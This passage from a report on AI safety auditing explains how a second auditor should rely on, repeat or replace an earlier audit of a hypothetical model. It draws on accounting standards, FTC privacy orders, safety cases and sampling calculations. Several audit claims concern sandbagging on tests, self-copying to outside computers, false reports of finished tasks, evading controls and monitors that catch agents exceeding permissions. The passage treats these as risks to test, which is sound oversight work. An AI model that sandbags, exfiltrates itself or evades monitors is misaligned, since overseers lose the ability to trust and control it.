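Repeating everything Ashdown did would take 60 person-days, which is still a serious drawback when evaluators are scarce. But Fernley can usually make this unnecessary by producing the records. The second auditor can also report that it found no adequate evidence, instead of repeating the test, and spend the time on other work. For minor claims, where assuming coverage would do little harm, the auditor could reasonably accept less documentation.

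The same reasoning applies when a model changes after an audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions they depend on, and to lapse automatically if an important one no longer holds. The developer then has to show that the finding still applies, which is fair because the developer is the first to know what it changed.

### What accountants do when a company changes auditors

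Accountants have long had to decide how much a new auditor can rely on the previous auditor's work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditing public companies. Its *AS 2610* covers communication between the outgoing auditor (the predecessor) and the new one (the successor).

The successor auditor has to start the inquiry. Before finally accepting the work, it asks the client to let the predecessor answer its questions fully. It asks the predecessor about management's honesty, disagreements over accounting, any fraud and why the client is changing auditors. If the client refuses permission or limits the answers, the successor must ask why and consider whether to take the job. The predecessor should answer promptly and fully. If it holds something back, for example because of a lawsuit, it must say that its answer is limited.

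The successor should also ask to see the predecessor's working papers. Predecessors usually allow this, but they decide which papers to show and which the successor may copy. The two firms must agree on how the successor will use the papers. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly*, Marcum Asia gave its draft papers on the software company Gridsum to the next auditor without such an agreement.

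The standard is strictest about reaudits, in which a successor audits accounts that the predecessor has already reported on. The successor can use the predecessor's working papers to plan its work, but they are never enough to support its opinion. If the successor can't get enough evidence of its own, it must qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

Under AS 2610, a company whose accounts can't be checked doesn't get a clean opinion. The standard doesn't mention a burden of persuasion, but the effect is close to treating a safety claim as unproven until the developer supports it. The standard also suggests that, to be fair, a second AI auditor must ask for the records before holding their absence against the developer.

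The standard includes an optional sample letter in which a successor agrees, in return for broader access, not to comment on whether the predecessor followed professional standards. This promise would be a bad model for AI audits, because a second auditor who signed it might be unable to publish that Ashdown had scored its tests wrongly. Limits on copying and sharing the papers are easier to accept.

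### The Facebook privacy assessments

A successor auditor can learn little from a predecessor who relied mainly on the company's own statements. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have its privacy programme assessed every two years. In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which covers the two years to February 11, 2017, the accounting firm PwC states that it examined "Management's Assertion" that the programme existed and was comprehensive. It judged the assertion against criteria specific to Facebook.

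PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. Yet Facebook's executives had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* notes that PwC's heavily redacted report doesn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about this.

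Gray argues that assessments of this kind can be circular, because the assessor certifies a privacy programme on the basis of management's own assertion that it is reasonable. Under a similar order, Google's assessments covered seven points, including whether the company had a written programme and employees working on it. The FTC's privacy cases usually involve something that a company overlooked or didn't properly disclose, so the company's own assertions are unlikely to reveal the problem. Gray had only redacted reports, so the assessors may have done more testing than she could see.

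She illustrates the difference with passwords. An assessor can confirm that a company has a policy against weak passwords, or can try to create an account with one and see whether the system allows it. For Fernley's claim about its monitors, the equivalent test would be to run an AI agent that deliberately exceeds its permissions and see whether anyone notices.

The FTC began requiring more of that kind of evidence in 2019, when it announced seven data security orders, including one against the credit bureau Equifax. The FTC said these orders required assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions, including independent samples, staff interviews and documents. Earlier orders had asked assessors to describe a company's safeguards and certify that they worked. Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security* explains that the new orders also required assessors to look for gaps and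 weaknesses.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) applied this approach to Facebook, as part of a settlement that included a $5 billion penalty. Several of its terms concern proof:

- No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by management.
- The assessor must identify the evidence it examined and explain why that evidence is sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and hand over all relevant material, except where it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege.
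- The assessor must keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC within 10 days of a written request. It cannot withhold them as confidential or as trade secrets.

The word "primarily" lets the assessor use managers' statements as leads or supporting evidence. But a finding based mainly on a company attestation, like those OpenAI can give Apollo, would break the rule.

The assessor working under the new order did find several gaps and weaknesses, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. In 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on Meta, as Facebook is now called. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023) notes that the published version of the FTC's case is heavily redacted, so the public can't judge how serious the problems were. The FTC's claims are also still allegations, and in April 2026 Meta was still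 asking a court to stop the proceedings, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

PwC had reported no problems, and the later assessor reported several. The new rule may explain the difference, but the privacy programme and the period had changed too, so one company's history can't prove that the rule worked.

Assessments like this can also take a huge amount of labour. The Dallas Express quotes Meta as saying that a single two-year assessment had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours, or about 25,000 eight-hour days. Meta had a reason to stress the figure because it was fighting the FTC, and its privacy programme covers several very large services. Even so, an AI auditor with a few weeks can't test everything a company says, so it has to save its own testing for the claims that matter most.

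### Safety cases

Even excellent records of a sound test don't show that a model is safe enough. For that, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The developer has to make the whole argument work, while a reviewer only has to find one important step that fails.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the main parts as specific claims, the evidence for them, the assumptions behind them and the conditions under which they hold. A simple case for Fernley's claim about novices and biological weapons might have four steps:

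1. Without its safeguards, Fernley 4 scores below 50% on questions about laboratory problems.
2. A model that scores below 50% gives a novice no material help.
3. The test brought out the best performance that a determined novice could get from the model.
4. Nothing has happened since the test that could raise the score.

Ashdown's result supports the first step only for the April checkpoint. The second step is an assumption, because Fernley and Ashdown agreed on the 50% mark but nobody has shown that a model just below it is harmless. The third is doubtful, because Ashdown used only two prompts per question and gave the model no web search. The fourth is false, because Fernley trained the model for two more weeks. The second auditor can therefore reject this safety case without showing that Fernley 4 is dangerous. Fernley also knows to start by repeating the test on the released checkpoint.

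Small doubts also add up. If each of the four steps were 90% likely to be true and the doubts were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is far below 99%, even though a reader might find each step convincing on its own.

According to the Forum, reviewers often check whether a developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, left out results that don't fit, argued in a circle or assumed that attackers will miss simple tricks. Fernley would make the first of these mistakes if it argued that its model never does badly on purpose because Ashdown saw no sign of this in 200 transcripts. Ashdown had only summaries of the model's reasoning, so it could easily have missed a sign.

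Reviewing a safety case also has limits. The documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice, and two competent reviewers can disagree about the same argument. So the reviewer still needs some direct tests.

Developers have to prove their claims only to the standard that the possible harm calls for, not with certainty. This answers the objection they sometimes raise that nobody can prove a negative, such as that a model will never help a terrorist. Developers also choose which claims to make. If Fernley can't show that its model is harmless without safeguards, it can make the narrower claim that the public product refuses dangerous requests, for which it has much better evidence. It should then stop making the broader claim.

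### Three hard cases

Suppose Ashdown's contract forbids it to discuss the audit with anyone. If the clause protects only Fernley, Fernley can waive it, much as an accounting client authorises its old auditor to talk to the new one. If Fernley refuses and can't show coverage another way, its claims remain uncovered.

But the clause might protect someone else. A government laboratory may have written the biology questions and classified them as secret, in which case Fernley can't give permission alone. The second auditor could send someone with security clearance, or ask Ashdown for a partial answer that is clearly marked as partial. If neither works, the claim is still uncovered because the second auditor has no new evidence, but the auditor shouldn't hold the lack of an answer against Fernley.

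Suppose Fernley deleted the April checkpoint in July to save storage. It could still show what Ashdown tested, using logs and transcripts, so coverage wouldn't be in doubt. But nobody could rerun the tests, which would make it harder to show that the findings were sound.

Accountants face a similar problem when they reaudit old accounts and can no longer count the stock that was in the warehouse. Under AS 2610, if the stock is material, they count some of it at a later date and test the transactions in between. They may also review records of earlier counts. A second AI auditor can likewise test the released model, read Ashdown's transcripts and examine the records of the last two weeks of training. However, nobody can subtract the effects of that training from the model's abilities the way an accountant subtracts deliveries from a later stock count. A test of the released model is therefore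 weak evidence of whether the April version was safe for Fernley's staff to use.

The reason for the deletion matters too. If Fernley routinely deletes old checkpoints, it loses only the chance to support its claim. If it deleted this one after the second auditor asked for it, the auditor has good reason to suspect the model would have done badly.

The last case is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and change. Suppose Fernley published the weights of a smaller model after an audit. A company called Larch then trained that model further to teach chemistry in schools and now advertises the result as independently audited. Larch knows what it changed and gains if customers trust the old audit, so it should have to show that its changes don't affect the findings.

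Larch may also need Fernley's records to show what the audit covered, and Fernley has no obvious reason to help. If Fernley won't, Larch's claims are not covered by the audit, even though Larch is not at fault. That is hard on Larch, but its customers would otherwise rely on an audit that nobody can match to the product they are buying. Larch can commission a new test of its own version.

If Fernley had claimed that its open model stays safe even when other people retrain it, however, the company would have to support that claim with tests of retrained versions, including some trained by people trying to remove the safeguards. Testing the original weights alone would not be enough, though Fernley wouldn't have to test every copy on the internet.

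## Choosing whether to rely on, repeat or replace the earlier audit

Once Fernley has produced its available records, the second auditor can decide how to treat each of Ashdown's findings. A sensible default is to check a sample of the work behind a finding and, if the sample is sound, rely on the rest. In some circumstances, though, the auditor should test the claim again, and in others set the finding aside.

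### Seven triggers for doing more

| Trigger | Response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Test the missing part | There is no finding to rely on |
| Materially changed model | Replace, unless a comparison shows that the change doesn't affect the claim | The finding is about a different model |
| Weak independence | Replace whatever the developer controlled | The developer could have steered the result |
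| Serious incident | Replace any finding that the incident contradicts, and overlap on claims tested in the same way | Either the finding was wrong or something has changed |
| Contrary evidence | Overlap, by a different method | The auditor needs both results to work out which is right |
| Result near a danger threshold | Overlap, with a larger or harder test | A small error could reverse the conclusion |
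| High stakes | Overlap, even if nothing seems wrong | Accepting a false claim would do too much harm |

A change to the model is material if it could plausibly alter the result for that claim. Fernley's late training on scientific tasks is material to the claim about novices and biological weapons. A stronger filter could change how often the public product refuses requests, but not what the model can do with its filters off, so the findings from safeguards-off tests would still apply.

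If the earlier audit was not fully independent, what the second auditor should do depends on what the developer controlled. If Fernley only chose and paid Ashdown, checking a sample is enough for most claims. If Fernley picked the biology questions, the second auditor has to replace the test, because checking Ashdown's scoring would not reveal badly chosen questions. If Fernley rewrote the conclusion but did not change the raw results, only the conclusion needs replacing.

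After a serious incident, the auditor should find out whether it fell within the scope of the earlier audit. Suppose a customer sees another customer's messages in Fernley 4. If the leak came through the ordinary product, the claim is false as it stands, even though Ashdown found no leaks in 1,000 attempts. If the leak came through another company's add-on, which Ashdown excluded, the finding still holds for what Ashdown tested, and the auditor should test add-ons. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after serious incidents and major releases, in addition to periodic audits.

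Contrary evidence has to be specific enough to test. A published method for getting Fernley 4 to break into networks would qualify, unlike a rumour that it can.

To decide whether a result is near a threshold, the auditor can ask how much the score might rise if testers tried harder. Ashdown made very little effort to bring out the model's best answers on biology, so the 34% score may be closer to the threshold than it looks.

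### A procedure for each claim

The triggers fit into a short procedure:

1. Check whether a law or contract already settles the matter. If it requires a new audit, the earlier results can help with planning but can't take the new audit's place.
2. Ask whether the earlier audit tested this claim on the model version that matters now or, for a company practice, in the period that matters. If it didn't, run a new test, unless someone has shown that the old finding carries over.
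3. Replace the finding if an incident has contradicted it or if the developer controlled how the auditor tested.
4. Overlap if there is contrary evidence, a narrow margin or a lot at stake.
5. Otherwise, check a sample. Rely on the finding if the sample holds up. If it doesn't, find out whether the errors could change the conclusion, and replace the finding if they could.
6. Write down the choice and the reason for it before any new results come in, so that nobody can suspect the auditor of choosing to suit the results.

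If a claim meets the conditions for both replacement and overlap, replacement takes priority, because weighing a new result against one the auditor doesn't trust is of little use. Full reliance, without a sample check, makes sense only when an error would do so little harm that the check isn't worth doing.

### How other fields reuse audits

**US federal grants.** *Relation to other audit requirements*, in eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, lets an organisation that spends federal grants have a "single audit" instead of separate financial audits of each grant. A federal agency must use the single audit as far as it provides the information the agency needs. The agency may still order another audit, but it must first search a central database for recent ones. It must then build on the documentation, sampling and testing other auditors have already done, and arrange funding for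 the full cost of the extra work.

An agency can also ask for the single audit to examine one programme in depth if it pays the extra cost. It should ideally ask at least 180 days before the financial year ends. A regulator or large customer could make a similar arrangement with an AI developer. Asking Fernley to add a claim to Ashdown's audit before it began would have been much cheaper than ordering a second audit afterwards.

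Under the "cross-reliance" rule in the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024), an independent audit of how a recipient used EU money must form the basis of the overall assurance if it followed internationally accepted standards. There must be enough evidence that the auditor was independent and competent, and the report and working documents must be available to the Commission and other authorities on request. The authorities keep their existing powers to carry out further audits.

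**Internal auditors.** A company's external financial auditors can use work by its internal auditors, within limits set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) forbids any use of the work if the internal auditors lack competence or a systematic approach, or if they lack objectivity, however competent they are.

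If the internal auditors pass that test, the outside auditor can use some of their work, but it must do more itself as the risk of error rises and as the work involves more judgement. Watching staff count the stock in a warehouse takes little judgement, so the outside auditor can often use an internal auditor's observations. Whether the company can stay in business is a significant judgement, so the outside auditor has to make it. The standard never requires the outside auditor to use internal auditors' work. If it does use that work, it must redo some of it and remains solely responsible for its opinion.

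Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "may continue to accept" these audit reports instead of doing routine inspections, according to its *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, but it still inspects manufacturers for compliance with rules on radiation from electronic products. *FDA's Utilization of MDSAP Audits*, a set of undated slides by the FDA official Neil Mafnas, adds that the programme does not replace inspections made for a specific cause, to follow up earlier violations, or before or after the FDA approves a device. Each regulator also reviews the audit report independently.

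**Transferred certificates.** Companies often pay a certifier to confirm that their management of quality or security meets an international standard. If a company changes certifiers, the new one can take over the certificate without a full audit. MD 2 (International Accreditation Forum, 2023) sets the conditions. The new certifier must review the old audit reports, unresolved problems, complaints, the company's dealings with regulators and its reasons for switching. It visits the company if the documents suggest a need, such as a major unresolved problem. If the old audit reports are missing, it must treat the company as a new client.

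IAF closed on January 1, 2026, and Global ACI replaced it. IAF's *GA Resolutions* does not list MD 2 among the withdrawn documents. Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) keeps IAF's mandatory documents in force for evaluations of Global ACI's members until Global ACI adopts its own. A certifier should therefore check whether a newer version of MD 2 exists.

### What carries over to AI models

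Several of these rules would work well for AI. A second auditor can look for earlier work before planning its own, ask for evidence of the earlier auditor's independence, and redo part of anything it uses. MD 2's rule on missing reports fits the principle that a claim counts as uncovered until the developer shows otherwise. The FDA's exceptions support treating an incident as a reason to look again, even after a favourable routine audit.

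The rules on grants and accounts concern a period that has ended, so they are harder to apply to a model, which can change after the audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites a 2024 figure that major AI models came out about every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit could be three releases out of date by the time the next one is due.

According to the same paper, findings about a model's behaviour and abilities go out of date fastest, because jailbreaks, prompting methods and the models themselves keep changing. Findings about systems, such as logging and access controls, last longer, and those about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest. This ranking rests on judgement, not measurement, but it suggests that a second auditor should expect to redo capability tests for each major release, while it might rely for a year on a sound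 finding about who can copy the model's weights. Ashdown tested only the model, so Fernley has only the kind of findings that go out of date fastest.

MD 2 also depends on an accreditation system, which AI auditing doesn't yet have. Both certifiers must be accredited by an outside body that has assessed their competence. That body can suspend or withdraw the accreditation of a certifier that won't hand over its documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Until something like this exists, a second auditor has to judge the first auditor's competence for itself and may have no way to make the first auditor cooperate.

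AI evaluators also have fewer settled methods than accountants, who usually agree on how to count stock. Biologists, for example, may disagree about which questions show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. By the logic of ISA 610, a second AI auditor can safely reuse the parts of an earlier audit that take little judgement, such as version numbers, logs and answers scored against a fixed key, but should be much more careful with the choice of questions and the interpretation of the score.

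### Whether to start afresh

Some people would prefer the second auditor to ignore the first audit, for two good reasons. First, an auditor that reuses Ashdown's questions, prompts and 50% danger mark will repeat any mistake in them, and even one that only reads the report may end up looking where Ashdown looked. Second, Fernley would like the second auditor to accept Ashdown's favourable findings, and an auditor that wants to work for Fernley again has a reason to do so. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

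Some auditors have more to lose than others by upsetting a developer. Buck writes that Redwood Research depends little on official relationships with AI developers, so losing those relationships would be unpleasant but would not threaten its existence. Such an organisation is better placed to reject a finding that the developer likes.

One reason to rely on the earlier audit is that evaluators are scarce and repeating sound tests is expensive. A new audit also gives more people access to sensitive systems. A team that repeats Ashdown's network or biology tests needs a version of the model without safeguards, and someone on the team could misuse or lose it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that deeper technical access makes an audit better but increases the security risk. The developer's engineers may also have to stop other work to support the tests,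 which can delay a release.

Starting afresh solves the problems that motivate it only if the second audit differs from the first in ways that address them. A new firm that asks the same questions can make the same mistakes, and a new firm that Fernley chooses and pays faces the same pressure. If both are true, Fernley has paid full price for a second audit that adds little. Using different methods reduces shared errors, and having someone else choose the auditor reduces pressure from the client. Neither change requires the second auditor to discard Ashdown's raw results.

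Starting over is reasonable when the developer controlled the whole earlier audit, or when the auditor was dishonest or incompetent. Otherwise, deciding claim by claim leaves more time for the claims where a new test could change the conclusion.

### Replacing only the analysis

Buck's distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence suggests a cheaper kind of replacement, in which the second auditor keeps the earlier test results and redoes only the conclusions. Buck expects that when AI risks are greatest, outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts, and companies will report the rest. Whoever analyses the overall risk will then be several steps away from most of the tests. For example, Buck sees little benefit in having the organisation that judges a company's overall safety also employ the people who test the company's network by trying to break into it.

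The medical device programme already works somewhat like this. One organisation audits the manufacturer, and each regulator reads the report and reaches its own decision.

The approach would suit Fernley's claim that its public product refuses to help make biological weapons. If Ashdown counted half-answers as refusals, a new analyst could discover this by reading the 400 transcripts. Reading them would take much less time than repeating the requests, and nobody else would need access to Fernley's systems.

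However, an analyst can only work with what the testers recorded. No analysis of Ashdown's 20 attempts to break into a network can show what the model would do with a bigger budget, because Ashdown never spent more than $50 on an attempt. Choosing what to test is also a matter of judgement, so bias can enter before there are any results to analyse. The analyst should therefore ask the developer and the testers separately for a complete list of tests, including any they stopped early or left out of the report.

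Testers may also keep private some of the facts that their published conclusions depend on. Buck puts dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute in this category. To do more than repeat the testers' conclusion, a new analyst would need to see those facts under the same confidentiality terms.

A second auditor can replace only the analysis if the earlier tests were suitable and the records are complete. Otherwise, the auditor also needs new tests.

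### Whether a repeat is worth its cost

Even when there is a reason to repeat a test, the auditor has limited time. Let *e* be the chance that the earlier finding is wrong, *d* the chance that a repeat would detect the error, *L* the loss that detecting it would avoid, and *C* the cost of the repeat. The repeat is worth doing if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Fernley, for example, claims that its model can't break into a well-defended network on its own. All the figures here are invented. If a person-day costs $5,000, including computing, Ashdown's 60 days would have cost $300,000, the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-1 audit. A repeat that allows the model much more expensive attempts would take 15 days and cost $75,000.

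The second auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that Ashdown's finding is wrong, and a 50% chance that the new test would reveal this. If it did, Fernley could restrict the model before attackers did $20 million of damage. The expected benefit is

0.10 × 0.50 × $20,000,000 = $1,000,000,

which is far more than $75,000. The auditor's 10% is only a guess, but the decision doesn't depend much on it. The repeat would break even if the chance of an error were only 0.75%.

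The method matters more. If the auditor reran Ashdown's cheap attempts, they would probably fail for the same reason as before. The chance of detecting the error might be only 5%, which would reduce the expected benefit to $100,000. Suppose also that giving another team the model without safeguards creates a one in 1,000 chance of a leak that would cost $50 million. This adds $50,000 to the expected cost of either test, bringing each to $125,000 if both take 15 days. The more expensive attempts are still clearly worthwhile, but repeating Ashdown's method would now cost more than its expected benefit.

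The result is different for the claim that the model rarely reports finishing a task that it hasn't finished. Here a sample check is worth the cost, but a full repeat is not. Repeating Ashdown's test would take four days and cost $20,000. With a 10% chance of an error, an 80% chance of detecting it and $100,000 of avoidable loss, the expected benefit is only $8,000. The auditor could instead spend half a day rescoring some of the 300 tasks, at a cost of $2,500. If this had a 40% chance of detecting an error, the expected benefit would be $4,000.

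Each trigger increases one side of the formula. Weak independence, a changed model and contrary evidence increase the chance that the finding is wrong for the model in question, and high stakes increase the loss. The triggers can therefore guide an auditor who lacks reliable figures, as auditors usually will for the gravest risks. Nobody can sensibly estimate the loss from a biological attack, and almost any estimate would justify another test. For claims about such risks, the formula is more useful for comparing methods than for deciding whether to test again.

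The loss should include harm to everyone, not just to whoever pays for the audit. Fernley would pay the $75,000, but other companies would suffer most of the damage from a break-in. Fernley might therefore refuse a repeat that is well worth doing, which gives a regulator or customer a reason to insist on it. The loss should exclude harm that the second audit can no longer prevent. If Fernley had already published the model's weights, finding the error would prevent much less damage, because Fernley couldn't take them back.

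### Sorting Fernley's 12 claims

Suppose the second auditor has 60 person-days, the same as Ashdown. Applying the procedure to the coverage record gives this plan:

| Claim | Trigger | Response | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The public product refuses to help make biological weapons | High stakes, and tests in English only | Overlap: rescore a sample and test other languages | 3 |
| 2. It refuses to help make chemical weapons | High stakes, and tests in English only | Overlap: the same | 2 |
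| 3. Its filters block known jailbreaks | Missing coverage of jailbreaks published since May | Overlap: test the new ones | 4 |
| 4. It does not reveal one user's data to another | None, if the claim excludes add-ons | Rely after checking a sample | 0.5 |
| 5. The model cannot break into a well-defended network on its own | High stakes, and no expensive attempts | Overlap: allow more expensive attempts | 15 |
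| 6. It rarely reports finishing a task that it has not finished | None, for tasks up to an hour | Rely after checking a sample | 0.5 |
| 7. Without safeguards, it gives a novice no material help making a biological weapon | Changed model and high stakes | Replace | 9 |
| 8. It cannot copy itself to outside computers and keep running | Changed model | Replace | 6 |
| 9. It does not deliberately do badly in tests | Changed model | Replace, and read the full reasoning | 5 |
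| 10. Fernley's monitors catch AI agents that exceed their permissions | Missing coverage | New test | 6 |
| 11. Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights | Missing coverage | New test by a security firm, which the auditor analyses | 1 |
| 12. The model has not tried to get round controls during internal use | Missing coverage | New examination of internal records | 8 |

For claims 4 and 6, the auditor accepts a narrower claim than Fernley made. It should say so in its report, because customers who use add-ons or give the model day-long tasks can't rely on either finding.

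The changed-model trigger is particularly strong for claim 8 because a model that has become better at long programming tasks may also be better at copying itself to another computer and staying there.

Testing Claim 11 requires specialists in breaking into computer systems, whom the second auditor may not have. A security firm spends 10 days trying to break in, and the auditor spends one day analysing the results. The auditor should still apply the usual questions about control to the security firm, especially if Fernley chose it.

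Together, the auditor and the security firm spend 70 days. Repeating Ashdown's tests in full, with the same work on claims 5 and 10 to 12, would take 89 days. Reusing Ashdown's work therefore saves 19 days, or $95,000. The saving would be larger if Ashdown had tested claims 7 to 9 on the released checkpoint, which arrived a week into its audit. Fernley could have avoided much of the 20 days now spent on those claims by starting the audit a week later, though this might have delayed the release.

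## Designing tests that overlap with the earlier audit

The plan for Fernley 4 allots 24 of the second auditor's 60 person-days to tests that overlap with Ashdown's audit on four claims. Before starting them, the auditor should decide which mistakes in Ashdown's work each test could reveal.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by function. For confirmation, an assessor examines how someone else carried out a test and whether the results support the conclusion. For robustness, an assessor tests the same safety claim with its own methods. For supplementation, an assessor adds expertise or staff that the original team lacked. The Forum was describing outsiders who work alongside a developer's own testers, but a second auditor can perform the same functions when following up on an earlier audit.

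The Fernley plan includes all three. Rescoring Ashdown's transcripts on biological weapons is confirmation, and running more expensive attempts to break into a network is a robustness test. Hiring a security firm to try to steal the model's weights is supplementation, which fills a gap in Ashdown's audit but provides no evidence about whether the rest of the audit was right.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or past one might also need robustness tests. This is a sensible default, but the estimate of that distance usually comes from the earlier test, and a test done with as little effort as Ashdown's biology test can overstate it.

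Confirmation and robustness testing include four main kinds of work:

| Method | What the second auditor does | Mistakes it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the earlier test under the same conditions | Software bugs, scoring errors, lucky results | A badly chosen test |
| Methodology review | Studies the design of the test without running it | Questions that don't measure the danger, or that are too easy or too hard | Bugs that appear only when the test runs |
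| Review of the whole argument | Follows the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion | Hidden assumptions and omitted evidence | Safeguards that work differently in practice |
| The auditor's own methods | Designs a new test of the same claim | Flaws that the earlier test could not have found | Whether the earlier auditor ran its own test correctly |

**Replication.** According to the Forum, assessors mostly replicate results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They often find that a small change in a prompt affects the score, or that the original team ran the test incorrectly. They need a nearly identical model and full documentation, which can be hard to get. Even then, the two scores will rarely match exactly. Fernley 4 refused 396 of Ashdown's 400 requests for help with biological weapons. If its true refusal rate is 99%, a repeat could easily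 produce 393 refusals or 399, and neither would show that Ashdown made a mistake.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI trained the model further for harmful purposes to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA, a biology test, because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. A flaw in ProtocolQA could therefore have decided whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable. OpenAI said it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and it told METR why it rejected the rest. A later auditor can start by checking whether any of the rejected recommendations would have changed the result.

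**Review of the whole argument.** METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The Forum says such reviews work best when the reviewer has enough time and can discuss problems with the developer as they arise. Each review covers only one point in time, so it may miss safeguards that weaken later.

The second auditor can use its own methods, such as designing new tasks or attacking the safeguards as a criminal might. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that US government testers found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. When several assessors reach similar conclusions by different methods, those conclusions deserve more confidence. But new methods take time to develop and vary in quality, so a new test may find nothing because it is poorly designed.

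Only replication and the auditor's own methods involve testing the model again. The two kinds of review cost less and can show which new tests are worth running.

### How many results to re-check

Suppose Ashdown scored a share *p* of its results wrongly, and the second auditor re-checks *n* of them at random. Each re-check has a 1 − *p* chance of landing on a correct score, so the chance of finding at least one error is

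1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the scores are wrong, 59 re-checks give a 95% chance of finding an error. The rarer the errors, the more re-checks the auditor needs:

| Share of results that are wrong | Re-checks for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the auditor picks individual results at random, so the calculation is invalid if Fernley picks them. It is also invalid if the auditor reads every transcript from a single day, because a careless scorer may have made all the errors on a different day.

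The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error it comes across. If the auditor would spot only 80% of them, it should replace *p* with 0.8*p*. With 5% of the scores wrong, it would then need 74 re-checks instead of 59.

The simple formula overstates the work needed when there are few results, because each re-check uses up part of the set. If *K* of *N* results are wrong, the exact chance of missing them all is

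(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …,

with one fraction for each re-check. Ashdown gave the model 300 tasks to see whether it would falsely report finishing them. If Ashdown scored 15 of these wrongly, 54 re-checks would give a 95% chance of finding an error. The correction makes more difference for the 20 attempts to break into a network. If Ashdown scored one wrongly, the chance of finding it is *n*/20, so the auditor would need 19 re-checks and might as well read all 20 logs.

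The half-day check planned for the 300 tasks had an assumed 40% chance of detecting an error. Ten re-checks would give that chance if 5% of the scores were wrong. At the same speed, 54 re-checks would raise it to 95%, but they would take 2.7 days and cost $13,500. Under the earlier assumptions of a 10% chance of an error and $100,000 of avoidable loss, their expected benefit would be only $9,500, so the smaller check is the better choice.

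However, the auditor shouldn't claim too much for a small check. If all ten scores are right, the auditor can rule out only error rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Why the second method should differ from the first

A second audit provides much less protection if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. Let *q* be the chance that an audit misses a serious flaw, and suppose it is the same for both audits. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the audits always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss the flaw is

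*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is the chance that two independent audits both miss the flaw, and the second is the extra risk from shared weaknesses. If each audit has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, both miss it 4% of the time when *r* is 0, 12% when *r* is 0.5 and 20% when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, the second audit therefore doesn't lower the chance of missing the flaw.

If Ashdown has missed a flaw, a second audit has an 80% chance of finding it when the two audits' misses are independent, but a 40% chance when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

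A somewhat weaker auditor can therefore be the better choice if its methods differ from Ashdown's. Suppose one candidate misses 20% of flaws but uses methods much like Ashdown's, so that *r* is 0.5, while another misses 30% but shares none of Ashdown's weaknesses. The chance that Ashdown and the new auditor both miss a flaw is 12% with the first candidate and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% with the second.

To measure *r*, someone would need a large collection of known flaws and a record of which audits missed them. An auditor planning a test won't have these, but it can look for things that would raise *r*, such as both audits using the same questions, the same AI model to grade the answers or the same information from the developer. For example, METR relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI when it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR's judgement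 is therefore not fully independent of OpenAI's own assessment.

Replication copies the first test, so *r* stays high for flaws in the test's design. The second auditor should usually replicate only enough to check whether the earlier results are accurate, and spend most of its testing time on a different method.

### One model under two harnesses

Two audits can get very different scores from the same model even when neither contains a mistake. One common reason is that they use different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory during a test.

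ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

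| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
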